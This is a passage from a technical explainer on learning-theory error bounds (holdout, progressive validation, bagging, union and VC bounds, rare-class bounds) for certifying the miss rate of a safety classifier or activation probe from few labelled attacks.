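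Progressive validation adds each test example to the training set once the classifier has been tested on it. Our developer would train on 30 positives and test the classifier on the 31st, then add that positive, retrain, test on the 32nd, and continue to the 60th. This produces 30 classifiers, trained on between 30 and 59 positives, with one test result for each. The guarantee again applies to a classifier chosen at random from these 30.

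The tests are not independent, since earlier test examples influence later classifiers. But Blum and colleagues prove that Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly as it does for a holdout set of 30, because each classifier is complete before its own test example arrives. With no misses, the inequality gives a bound of 22.3%. Kääriäinen and Langford replaced it with a sharper calculation, which assumes that an opponent chooses each classifier's error rate after seeing all previous results. Their bound is somewhat higher than the binomial bound but well below Hoeffding's, so for the developer it would lie between 9.5% and 22.3%.

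Progressive validation offers the best tradeoff of the three in theory, because the average classifier has trained on about 45 positives instead of 30 and the bound is nearly as good. The benefit depends on how quickly the extra examples improve the classifier. Blum and colleagues built an artificial problem with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one of which always matches the correct label. The learner discards features that contradict the training data and takes a majority vote among the rest. Its accuracy stays close to 50% for roughly the first ten examples and then climbs quickly. Near that point, holding back ten examples for testing produced a far worse classifier than progressive validation did. Few real problems have such a sharp threshold, and retraining a fine-tuned language model 30 times takes a lot of compute.

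### The bounds on small data sets

Kääriäinen and Langford computed all these bounds on 29 combinations of a learning algorithm (decision trees or support vector machines) and a standard data set. They removed the labels from 10% of each data set and used this part to measure the classifiers' actual error rates. The holdout and progressive methods tested on 10% of the remaining data, and cross-validation and bagging used ten rounds. They set δ to 0.01 and averaged the results over ten runs. For four of the smaller data sets, the table shows the measured error rate followed by the bound, both in per cent. These are pooled error rates, not miss rates.

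| Data set | Holdout | Progressive | Cross-validation | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.45 / 11.55 | 2.17 / 10.49 | 2.17 / 16.29 | 1.88 / 8.60 |
| Vote | 4.55 / 22.99 | 4.55 / 30.40 | 2.95 / 25.49 | 2.05 / 13.95 |
| Australian | 13.04 / 31.12 | 13.91 / 33.18 | 15.36 / 32.30 | 13.77 / 23.29 |
| Heart | 20.37 / 50.10 | 21.85 / 52.54 | 20.37 / 52.91 | 23.33 / 36.56 |

Bagging had the lowest bound in all four cases and in 21 of the 29 combinations. Cross-validation never had the lowest bound. However, bagging's classifiers had a higher error rate than the holdout classifier in 23 combinations. On the heart data, their error rate was 23.3%, compared with 20.4% for the holdout classifier.

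The comparison favors bagging, because bagging tested each classifier on about 37% of the labelled data, while the holdout method tested on only 10%. A single holdout set of 37% would have had the same advantage without dividing δ among ten rounds. The results are better evidence that small data sets need large test sets than that bagging is better than the holdout method.

Kääriäinen and Langford conclude that no single method is best at producing both a good classifier and a tight bound. When confidence matters most, they recommend either a large test set or the bagging bound, and of the two they prefer the test set if a random classifier would be a problem. In his overview *The State of Tight Bounds*, Langford also rates methods that use labelled data kept out of training as the best available for judging future error.

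### Carrying a bound over to the final classifier

For developers who care most about accuracy, Kääriäinen and Langford offer a way to bound the error of the classifier trained on all the data. If the final classifier gets an input wrong, then either the randomised classifier gets it wrong too or the two disagree. So

error of the final classifier ≤ error of the randomised classifier + probability that they disagree.

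Cross-validation or bagging bounds the first term. Bounding the second needs no labels, because the developer can run both classifiers on unlabelled inputs and count the disagreements. The binomial formula turns this count into an upper bound. Each bound uses half of δ.

The same method works for a single holdout set, so a developer could test a classifier trained on 30 positives, retrain on all 60, and still have a valid bound for the retrained classifier.

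On the small data sets, the transfer roughly doubled the bagging bound, from 8.6% to 17.9% for breast cancer, from 14.0% to 32.3% for vote, and from 36.6% to 65.7% for heart. The final classifiers' measured error rates were 2.2%, 2.3% and 20.7%.

A company with a popular chatbot has almost unlimited unlabelled inputs, but they are little help in using this method to bound a safety classifier's miss rate. For the miss rate, the second term is the probability that the randomised classifier flags a *harmful* input and the final classifier passes it. Ordinary traffic contains hardly any harmful inputs, and without labels the developer cannot tell which disagreements involve them.

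Suppose that in every 100,000 inputs, the final classifier passes 20 that the randomised classifier would flag. Nearly all of these are probably false alarms that the final classifier has corrected, but the calculation has to allow for all 20 being attacks. At the prevalence in our example, 100,000 inputs contain about 60 attacks, so the disagreement adds 33 percentage points to the bound on the miss rate. Using more traffic would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement but would not reduce it.

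Measuring disagreement on inputs that the developer knows to be harmful doesn't help either, because those are labelled positives, and testing the final classifier on them directly gives a better bound. The method could be useful with an unlabelled source in which, for example, half of the inputs are harmful, because the bound would then only double the measured disagreement. The attacks in that source would have to come from the same population as the 60 positives.

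### Picking the best of several classifiers

Developers also use withheld data to choose between classifiers, which invalidates the ordinary holdout bound. Suppose a developer has 100 classifiers, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and their misses are independent. Each classifier has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 withheld attacks, but the chance that at least one of them does is 99%. The developer would pick an apparently perfect classifier and claim a bound of 9.5%, which is below its true miss rate.

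The standard correction uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. With k candidates, the developer computes each bound with δ/k in place of δ. All k bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound for the chosen classifier holds with at least that probability, however the developer made the choice. The table gives the results at 95% confidence when the chosen classifier misses nothing.

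| Candidates | 30 positives | 60 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 28.1% | 15.2% |

The column for 60 is for a developer choosing between prompts for a general language model. In both columns the bound grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The correction is almost exact when the candidates' misses are unrelated; a direct calculation for that case, with 100 candidates and 30 positives, gives 22.3%. It is too pessimistic when candidates tend to miss the same attacks, but tightening the bound to reflect this requires further assumptions. The union bound also needs a finite list of candidates, so VC theory is used when a threshold or weight can take any value.

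Instead of correcting the bound for the number of candidates, the developer can split the withheld positives, choosing a classifier on 15 and testing it on the other 15. If it misses none of the second 15, the upper bound on its miss rate is 18.1% at 95% confidence, however many candidates there were. At the same confidence level, splitting gives a tighter bound than the correction when there are more than 20 candidates, provided the chosen classifier misses no test positives under either method.

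A better plan is to choose a classifier without using the withheld positives. The developer can run cross-validation within the 30 training positives, select the settings that do best, retrain on those 30, and test the result once on the other 30. If there are no misses, the bound is 9.5%, because only one classifier is tested on the holdout set. Cross-validation on 30 positives is noisy and may select poor settings, but that would make the classifier worse without invalidating the bound.

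*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) uses the same folds to choose a candidate and to bound its error. It bounds the expected test error of every candidate in a fixed list by its cross-validation error plus two kinds of penalty. One reflects how much the trained model changes when a fold is left out, and the other grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If two candidates have equal cross-validation error, the more stable one gets the lower error bound. The penalties vanish only as the data set grows, so they may still be large with 60 positives.

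### A hundred seeds for each probe

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind selected probes for Gemini this way. Training a probe starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and different seeds can produce noticeably different probes. For each probe design, they trained with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They then scored that probe on test data they had not used to choose the seed.

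Choosing the seed reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 points for the median design, compared with using the seed that ranked in the middle on validation data. For one design the chosen seed was slightly worse, at 8.6% instead of 8.4%. The choice of design mattered far more. The test error of the middle-ranked seed ranged from 2.7% for the best design to 8.4% for the worst.

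The study also lists the lowest test error that any seed achieved for each design, which shows why the separate test set was necessary. For one design, the median seed had a test error of 7.6%, the seed chosen on validation data had 4.5%, and the luckiest seed had 2.2%. If the researchers had chosen the seed on the test data, they would have reported about half the error.

The validation data included 483 short attacks. If the classifier missed none of them, a union bound over 100 seeds would raise the upper bound on its miss rate only from 0.6% to 1.6%. The same search would raise the bound much more for a developer with 30 withheld positives.

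Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It produced about 2,500 probe designs and scored them on validation data. The winning designs also improved on the test data, but by less than on the validation data. The researchers think that much of the early progress came from lucky seeds, and they reduced the problem by averaging over several seeds for each design.

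With 30 positives and no misses, a union bound over 2,500 candidates would give an upper bound of 30.3% on the miss rate. But it would not be valid for this kind of search, because the candidates were not fixed in advance. The scores of early designs determined which later designs the system created.

### Reusing a holdout set

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between testing a fixed list of candidates and using each test result to build the next classifier. Correcting for the number of candidates is easy when the list is fixed. When a developer builds a new classifier after seeing earlier results, information about the holdout set gets into that classifier, and correcting for the number of tests is no longer enough.

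One remedy for reusing a test set is to count every classifier the developer could have built in response to the results. Suppose each test reveals only whether the classifier met a fixed standard. The second classifier may depend on the first result, so it has two possible versions, the third has four, and the tenth has 512. Ten rounds therefore involve up to 1,023 possible classifiers. For a classifier that misses none of 30 positives, a union bound over all of them gives an upper bound of 28.2% on the miss rate, compared with 16.2% for ten classifiers fixed in advance. If each test instead reveals the number of misses, there are 31 possible results per round, and the bound after ten rounds is about 68%. Reading the missed prompts would reveal much more than the number of misses.

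Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that gives the developer only indirect access to the holdout set. It compares a classifier's average result on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. The noise limits how much the developer can learn about individual examples. The number of queries the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that not too many of them reveal overfitting.

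This protection suits large holdout sets. With only 30 positives, noise large enough to conceal any single example would also hide the differences the developer wants to see. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a related weakness in the Ladder, which updates a team's score on a competition leaderboard only when the score clearly improves. With a small sample, contestants could still overfit the leaderboard severely.

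Evidence from large public benchmarks is more reassuring, at least about rankings. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews two studies from 2019. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image collection that researchers had reused for years, and found that models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test set as on the old one. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found that rankings on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a competition site, were a good guide to rankings on data the site had kept private. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more cautious, based on the competitions with the largest gaps between public and private scores, and treats the private scores as the better measure of a model.

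An error bound concerns the level of the error, so stable rankings are not enough to support one. Roth notes that every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set, and he attributes this to years of reuse. Slightly harder images could also lower every score, so the drop does not show how much reuse contributed. Under either explanation, an error bound computed from the old test set would have been far too low for the new images.

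Overfitting to the test set is a greater concern when the set is small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting even though contestants never saw the tasks. If all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, a union bound would increase Hoeffding's margin for 100 tasks from 12 to 25 percentage points. The margin would have to be larger still if contestants adjusted their entries in response to scores.

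Roth measured the effect of sample size by shrinking 239 data sets and repeating the same selection mistakes. With 50 examples in total, choosing the best of ten random seeds on the test data inflated AUC by 0.137 on average, and choosing the best of ten model configurations inflated it by 0.115. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 0.059 and 0.053. On a group of larger data sets with 10,000 examples, the inflation from seeds fell to 0.005, but the inflation from configurations was still 0.039, partly because some configurations were truly better than others. Logistic regression showed no seed effect because its training gives the same result from any seed. The data sets were tabular data rather than prompts, but a developer with 60 positives has a sample much closer in size to the smallest of these than to ImageNet.

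## The VC bound

Even a class as simple as thresholds on a score is infinite, so a union bound over its classifiers cannot be applied directly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this in 1971 by counting the different ways a class can label a finite sample instead of counting its classifiers.

### A bound for every classifier at once

Training picks a classifier to fit the sample, so a capacity bound has to meet a stricter condition than a holdout bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the positives, it must hold for every classifier in the class at once. It therefore holds for whichever one the developer ends up with, even if the developer uses the benign examples to choose among classifiers, tries a thousand seeds, or moves the threshold after reading the missed prompts.

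However, the developer must fix the class without looking at the 60 positives. A developer who uses them to pick the ten most useful of 4,096 activations, and then trains a linear classifier on those ten, has searched a much larger class than the linear classifiers on ten features chosen in advance. Similarly, thresholds on a score count as a class of VC dimension one only if the score comes from a model built without these positives.

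Domke's lecture notes, *Learning Theory*, mention a shortcut based on the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision, so every class is finite in practice. A threshold stored in 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the chosen threshold misses none of the 60 positives, a union bound over all these values gives an upper bound of 34% on the miss rate. With ten 32-bit weights there are 2^320 possible classifiers, and the bound rises to 98%. Counting this way makes the bound looser than necessary, because two thresholds that differ only in the last digit count as separate candidates even when they label every example alike.

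### Shattering and VC dimension

A threshold classifier flags every input whose score is at or above a threshold. Its labelling of n inputs with distinct scores depends only on where the threshold falls among those scores, so there are n + 1 possible labellings, however many values the threshold can take. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class of classifiers can produce on any n inputs. For threshold classifiers, Π(n) = n + 1, so Π(60) = 61.

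A class of classifiers shatters a set of n inputs if it can label them in all 2^n possible ways. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or pass any single input, but given two inputs with different scores, they cannot flag the lower one and pass the higher one. Classifiers that flag scores inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two inputs with different scores in all four ways but cannot flag the outer two of three inputs and pass the middle one.

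A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of features and compares it with a threshold. With two features, it draws a straight line across a plane and flags everything on one side. It can shatter three points that form a triangle, since a line can separate any corner from the other two. It cannot shatter any four points. If they form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

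A linear classifier on n features has a VC dimension of n + 1, as Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) note in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The VC dimension is therefore 11 for a linear classifier on 10 features and 4,097 for a linear probe on 4,096 activations.

Some classes have no largest shattered set. For example, a class that can flag any finite collection of intervals can shatter any number of points, so its VC dimension is infinite. Blumer and colleagues prove that a class can be learned from a fixed number of examples, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

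### The proof

A sample is unlucky if some classifier in the class catches all m training positives but has a true miss rate above ε. The developer wants to rule out such a sample, and Blumer and colleagues bound the probability of drawing one.

The first step is to replace the true miss rate with a count on a second, hypothetical sample of m positives from the same population. Theorists call this the ghost sample because nobody collects it. A classifier with a true miss rate above ε misses more than εm of the ghost positives on average. If m is at least 2/ε, it misses at least εm/2 of them with probability above one half. The probability of an unlucky sample is therefore less than twice the probability that some classifier misses none of the real positives and at least εm/2 of the ghost ones.

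The proof next pairs each real positive with a ghost positive. All 2m are independent draws from one population, so swapping the members of a pair changes no probabilities. The proof then holds the 2m positives fixed and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. For any particular pattern of at least εm/2 misses, the probability that all the misses end up in the ghost sample is at most 2^(−εm/2), because every relevant coin must fall the right way. Blumer and colleagues shuffle all 2m examples instead of swapping pairs and get the same bound.

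Only now does the union bound come in. Once the 2m positives are fixed, two classifiers that label them identically count as one. All the examples are harmful, so each labelling is also a pattern of misses, and there are at most Π(2m) patterns. Adding up their probabilities, and doubling the total to account for the first step, gives

probability of an unlucky sample ≤ 2 × Π(2m) × 2^(−εm/2).

This helps only if Π(2m) grows more slowly than the last factor shrinks. Sauer's lemma guarantees that it does. For a class with VC dimension d, and n at least d,

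Π(n) ≤ the sum, for i from 0 to d, of (n choose i) ≤ (en/d)^d.

The proof of the lemma removes one input x from a set of n and counts the labellings of the other n − 1. By induction, the limit for n − 1 inputs and dimension d applies to these labellings. Some of them extend to x in both ways, flagged and passed, and each of these adds one extra labelling to the count for the full set. The labellings that extend both ways cannot shatter d inputs, because those inputs and x would then form a shattered set of d + 1, more than dimension d allows. The number of extra labellings is therefore within the limit for n − 1 inputs and dimension d − 1. By Pascal's rule, the two limits add up to the limit for n inputs and dimension d.

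The lemma replaces an exponential bound on the number of labellings with a polynomial one. A set of 120 inputs has about 10^36 possible labellings, but a linear classifier on 10 features can produce at most about 10^15 of them.

### Two formulas with constants

Setting the probability of an unlucky sample equal to δ and solving for ε gives the zero-error bound. If the classifier misses none of the m training positives, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true miss rate is at most

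(2/m) × log₂(2Π(2m)/δ).

A classifier that misses some training positives needs a more general formula, which goes back to Vapnik. The proof again uses a ghost sample, but it compares the two miss counts by means of Hoeffding's inequality. In the form that Domke gives, the true miss rate is at most

training miss rate + √((d × (ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m).

*Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) states the same bound with an extra 1/m term, which would add 1.7 percentage points for 60 positives.

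The zero-error penalty shrinks roughly as 1/m and the general penalty as 1/√m, so the zero-error bound is much tighter for large samples. With few positives, the general bound can be tighter, because the square root of a number above one is smaller than the number itself.

### Sixty positives

The developer can apply both formulas to the 60 positives alone, which bounds the miss rate instead of the pooled error.

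For a threshold on a fixed score, Π(120) is 121, so the zero-error bound is (2/60) × log₂(4,840), or 40.8%. This is more than four times the 9.5% bound from holding out 30 positives. An argument specific to thresholds gives a much tighter bound, but the general VC bound needs 291 positives to reach 10%, ten times as many as a holdout set needs.

For a linear classifier on 10 features, the VC dimension d is 11 and the general penalty is 83 percentage points. The bound therefore allows a classifier that catches all 60 training positives to miss five in six new attacks. The zero-error formula gives an even looser bound of 197%.

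A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension far above 120, so the proof has to allow for all 2^120 labellings of the real and ghost positives. The zero-error formula then gives an error bound of 418%, and the general formula gives a penalty of 121 percentage points. To reduce the penalty to 10 points, the developer would need about 830,000 positives under the zero-error formula and about 3.5 million under the general one. At the prevalence in our example, the developer would need about 1.4 billion inputs to find 830,000 attacks.

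Published versions of these bounds differ enough in their constants to change the answer for a small sample. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses a general form with a factor of 8 under the square root, which raises the 83 points for ten features to 236, and caps results at 100%. Blumer and colleagues also give a simplified sample-size formula, under which the probe would need 2.3 million positives instead of 830,000. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses a different zero-error formula to certify control systems with unknown dynamics. Under that formula, the probe would need 1.2 million positives.

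### Tightening the proof

Some of this penalty comes from approximations in the proof, and Leboeuf and colleagues removed much of it. They took their approach from Langford's binomial tail inversion for holdout sets.

The standard proof is loose in several places. It counts only half the misses expected from a bad classifier in the ghost sample. Leboeuf and colleagues use the full expected number, which a classifier reaches with probability greater than one quarter under a mild condition. This raises the factor in front of the growth function from 2 to 4, which loosens the bound only slightly because the factor enters through a logarithm. They also replace the coin-toss limit with an exact calculation and let the ghost sample's size, m′, differ from the real sample's size, m.

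The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Suppose a classifier misses K of the m + m′ positives in the combined pool. If m of these positives are chosen at random as the real ones, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they include k or fewer of the misses. The method finds the smallest K for which this probability is at most δ/(4Π(m + m′)). The upper bound on the miss rate is (K − 1 − k)/m′.

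For a threshold with no misses and a ghost sample of 240, the pool holds 300 positives. A threshold can label these in 301 ways, so the probability for each labelling must be at most 1 in 24,080. If the pool contained 41 misses, all of them would fall in the ghost sample about once in 20,000 draws, which is too often. With 42 misses, this happens about once in 26,000 draws, so K is 42 and the bound is 41/240, or 17.1%.

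The table gives the bounds for a classifier that misses none of the 60 positives, with a ghost sample of 240 for the hypergeometric method.

| Classifier | VC dimension | Zero-error formula | General formula | Hypergeometric inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a fixed score | 1 | 41% | 41% | 17% |
| Linear, 10 features | 11 | 197% | 83% | 62.5% |
| Linear probe, 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 418% | 121% | 100% |

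Leboeuf and colleagues compared the methods on a larger problem, with 2,000 examples, a VC dimension of 50 and no training errors. Their bound was 16.5%. The best earlier bound, by Olivier Catoni, was 30.0%. Vapnik's general form gave 37.0%, and his relative deviation bound, designed for low error rates, gave 54.7%. Leboeuf and colleagues' bound is much tighter than earlier VC bounds, but a holdout set of 1,000 examples with no errors would give a bound of 0.3%.

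Choosing a good size for the ghost sample accounts for only part of the gain. Across 880 combinations of settings, it lowered the bound by 8% to 10% compared with a ghost sample the same size as the real one. When the training error is below about 10%, a ghost sample four times as large as the real one is usually close to the best choice. The developer has to choose the size before seeing the number of training errors.

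Asymptotically better bounds do not help at this scale. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) describes how chaining removed an unnecessary logarithm from the general bound. Leboeuf and colleagues calculated that one such bound has constants so large that it becomes tighter than Vapnik's only when the sample contains about 10^335 examples for each unit of VC dimension.

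They think few of the remaining steps in their proof can be improved without knowledge of the distribution. The steps that loosen the bound are the union bound over labellings and the use of the largest possible number of labellings instead of the typical number. Domke measured how loose a union bound is in a simple case, with 50 random linear classifiers on five features and samples of 50 examples. He drew 5,000 samples and recorded the largest gap between observed and true error among the classifiers on each. The median gap was 13.8 percentage points, while the union bound guaranteed only that the median would be below 23.0. The measured gap and the bound were closer at higher confidence levels.

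### The worst-case distribution

A better proof could not make this bound low enough to be useful for the probe. Suppose that attacks come in 4,097 equally common types, placed so that linear probes can label them in every possible way. Sixty positive training examples cover at most 60 types, and some linear probe flags exactly those types and passes all the others. That probe has no training misses, but its true miss rate is at least 98.5%. Any bound that holds for every probe and every distribution must therefore be at least that high.

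The same reasoning gives a minimum number of positives for a 10% bound. Suppose one common type accounts for 73% of attacks and the other 27% is spread evenly over 4,096 rare types. After 15,000 positives, about 37% of the rare types have still not appeared, and together they make up just over 10% of all attacks. Some probe in the class catches every type seen so far and misses all the unseen ones. The developer therefore needs more than 15,000 positives, while a simplified version of the hypergeometric bound shows that about 360,000 are enough. A better proof could lower the second number, but not below the first.

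For the linear classifier on 10 features, the approximations matter more. Suppose that ten rare types of attack each have a probability of 2.3% and one common type makes up the rest. In about 6.4% of samples of 60 positives, at least five of the rare types never appear, and some classifier in the class misses all the absent types but catches the rest. It has no training misses, but its true miss rate is at least 11.5%. A 95% bound can fail in at most 5% of samples, so no bound of this kind can be lower than 11.5% when there are no training misses. The hypergeometric method gives 62.5%, so the best possible bound for the class is between 11.5% and 62.5%.

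These examples assume that training returns the worst classifier consistent with the data. A good training method might avoid that classifier, but for an unfavourable distribution even the best method needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues proved that learning a class to within 10% error at 95% confidence takes at least 0.71 × d examples, or 2,909 for the probe. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, proves a minimum of (d − 1)/(32ε) for error rates ε up to one eighth and confidence of at least 99%. For the probe, this minimum is only 1,280 examples at 10% error, but it grows as the target error shrinks, whereas Blumer and colleagues' minimum stays below d.

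The proof takes a shattered set of points, puts most of the probability on one of them, and divides the rest equally among the others. If the sample contains no more than half of those other points, the learner has no information about the labels of the unseen ones and gets half of them wrong on average, however much computing power it has. Both results concern an unknown labelling with both harmful and harmless examples, since a learner that knew every example was harmful could flag everything.

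According to *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), methods that only minimise training error can need on the order of d × ln(1/ε)/ε examples for some classes, while the best methods, which include bagging, need on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles the corresponding question when no classifier in the class is perfect. Both results omit constant factors, so the developer can't calculate a numerical bound for 60 positives from either one.

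*A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) shows that the extra logarithm is, in general, necessary for linear classifiers. With two or more features, there are distributions on which some linear classifier has no training errors but a true error of order d × ln(n/d)/n, where n is the number of examples.

The exception is a line through a fixed origin in the plane. As the line rotates away from the correct position in either direction, the region it gets wrong only grows. The proof therefore only has to cover one region in each direction instead of hundreds of labellings, and the bound is ln(2/δ)/n. If some such line has every attack on its flagged side, a classifier of this kind that catches all 60 positives has a miss rate of at most 6.1%. The zero-error formula gives 44%. The geometry of a class can greatly affect the bound, even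 when its VC dimension is small.

Real attacks are unlikely to follow the worst distribution for a given class of classifiers. An exercise in Seldin's textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), asks students to construct a class of infinite VC dimension and a distribution for which, given more than 100 examples, there is a 95% probability that no classifier's true error exceeds its training error by more than one percentage point. An extreme solution puts all the probability on a single input, so any sample contains every input that can occur. Domke reports that the general bound on the gap between training and true error is often hundreds of times larger than the actual gap. He adds that the bound can still help in choosing between classes of different sizes, which requires only that it rank them sensibly. This doesn't help a developer who needs to report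 a miss rate.

Covering fewer classifiers can also improve a bound. Wu and colleagues compare their VC formula with the scenario approach, which applies when training solves a convex optimisation problem and covers only the solution of that problem. With ten adjustable coefficients, a 10% target and 95% confidence, the VC formula requires 3,515 samples and the scenario approach requires 280. For large neural networks, even covering only the classifiers that training tends to produce may not give a useful bound. Nagarajan constructed examples with more parameters than the data could determine, in which every bound that holds uniformly over a class is vacuous.

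## What a rare harmful class does to capacity bounds

The VC bounds on the miss rate used the 60 positives and ignored the 100,000 negatives. Much of the theory of rare classes starts instead from one pooled sample of n inputs, each positive with probability p, so the expected number of positives is np. In the running example, n is 100,060, p is about 0.0006 and np is 60. Using the negatives as well might tighten the bound on misses, but a careless proof that includes them makes the bound far looser.

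### Dividing by p

The miss rate is the probability that an input is both harmful and missed, divided by p. The simplest approach is to bound that joint probability from the pooled sample and then divide by p. This leaves out false alarms, which were enough to ruin the bound on pooled error. Hoeffding's margin for a sample of n is of order 1/√n, so after the division it is of order

1/(p√n).

In the running example, this is about 5.3, or 530 percentage points. The actual Hoeffding margin for one fixed classifier at 95% confidence is 645 points. Applying the same inequality to the 60 positives alone gives a margin of 15.8 points.

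With the number of positives fixed at 60, 1/(p√n) equals √n/60, which grows with n. If the developer collected ten million benign examples, the rate would rise from 5.3 to about 53. Extra benign examples cannot make the classifier's misses harder to estimate, so this growth comes from a flaw in the method.

*Class-Weighted Classification* (Xu, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound with two penalties, only one of which has this defect. The capacity term scales as 1/√(np), but the term that depends on δ scales as 1/(p√n). With two classes and all the weight on misses, the δ term alone is 716 points in the running example. According to Aghbalou and colleagues, most earlier finite-sample results on imbalanced classification have the 1/(p√n) rate, which is uninformative when p is below 1/√n. In the running example, 1/√n is 0.0032, about five times p. At this prevalence, the developer would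 need 2.8 million inputs to bring the rate below 1.

### The variance of a rare event

Hoeffding's margin ignores how little a rare event varies. An input is harmful and missed with probability at most p, so the variance of this event is also at most p. Its observed frequency in n inputs has a standard deviation of at most √(p/n), and dividing by p gives

√(p/n) / p = 1/√(np).

This is about 0.13 in the running example, 41 times smaller than 5.3. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, gives a margin of 33 points for one fixed classifier. The sample size now matters only through np, so adding negatives does not change the bound.

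The figures 5.3 and 0.13 are rates, which describe how a margin shrinks as data accumulate. They omit constants and capacity terms that can be very large, so neither is a usable bound. A rate of 0.13 does not mean that the miss rate is within 13 percentage points of its training value.

*Uniform concentration bounds for frequencies of rare events* (Lhaut, Sabourin and Segers, 2021) reaches the better rate with a "conditioning trick". If K of the n inputs fall in a rare region, those K behave like an ordinary sample of size K from that region. The VC bounds computed from the 60 positives alone already treat them as such a sample, so they don't have the 1/(p√n) problem.

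*Learning the dependence structure of rare events* (2015) proves a VC inequality for low-probability regions but leaves its constant unspecified. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) describes that constant as "nearly impossible to trace" and derives an explicit one by a different method. Lhaut and colleagues compare four bounds with explicit constants. For a threshold and 60 positives, the bound they consider best gives a margin of 104 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 8,200 positives.

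### Relative deviation bounds

A classifier that misses few attacks has an even lower variance than p suggests. Relative deviation bounds exploit this by making the margin depend on the error rate itself. In the version that Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove, every classifier in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

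R − R̂ ≤ 2√(R × L), where L = (ln S + ln(4/δ)) / n.

R is the true error, R̂ is the training error, and S is the expected number of ways the class can label 2n random inputs. R appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

R ≤ R̂ + 2√(R̂ × L) + 4L.

With no training errors, only the 4L term remains, and it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Vapnik stated the first bounds of this type, but his proof and several later ones relied on an unproved fact about the binomial distribution. Greenberg and Mohri proved that fact in 2013.

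To bound the miss rate, the developer takes R to be the probability that an input is harmful and missed, then divides the bound on R by p. If the classifier misses no training positives, the bound on the miss rate is 4(ln S + ln(4/δ))/(np), which scales as 1/(np), or 0.017 here. Two samples of this size contain about 120 positives, which a threshold can split in 121 ways, so S is 121. Negatives do not add to S because only harmful inputs can be missed. The bound is then 61%.

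Replacing S with the growth function would mean counting splits of all 200,120 inputs, which would raise the bound to 111%. *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* (2025) gives a convenient form of this worst-case version. The expected number of missed attacks in n inputs is at most 4 ln(4Π(2n)/δ) plus twice the number missed in training. For a threshold that misses no attacks in training, this bound is 66 missed attacks, which is more than the 60 attacks expected in total.

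The table compares the bounds for a threshold on a fixed score that misses no positives.

| Method | Data | Bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General VC formula, divided by p | Pooled sample | 2,211% |
| Relative deviation, worst-case count | Pooled sample | 111% |
| Lhaut and colleagues, divided by p | Pooled sample | 104% |
| Relative deviation, expected count | Pooled sample | 61% |
| General VC formula | 60 positives | 41% |
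| Hypergeometric inversion | 60 positives | 17% |
| Exact holdout bound | 30 withheld positives | 9.5% |

### The balanced risk

When harmful examples are rare, training a classifier to minimise pooled error favours one that flags nothing. A common remedy is to minimise the balanced risk, which is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. In the running example, this gives each attack as much weight as 1,667 benign inputs. A classifier that misses 6 of 60 attacks and flags 100 of 100,000 benign inputs has a balanced risk of 5.05%, while one that flags nothing has a balanced risk of 50%.

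Weighting the two error rates equally is a convention, though, and may not suit a deployed system. The classifier with the lowest possible balanced risk flags every input whose probability of being harmful is at least p, which is only 0.06% here. A classifier that missed 4% of attacks and flagged 1% of benign inputs would have a balanced risk of 2.5%, about half that of the first classifier above, but it would raise 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 benign inputs instead of 100.

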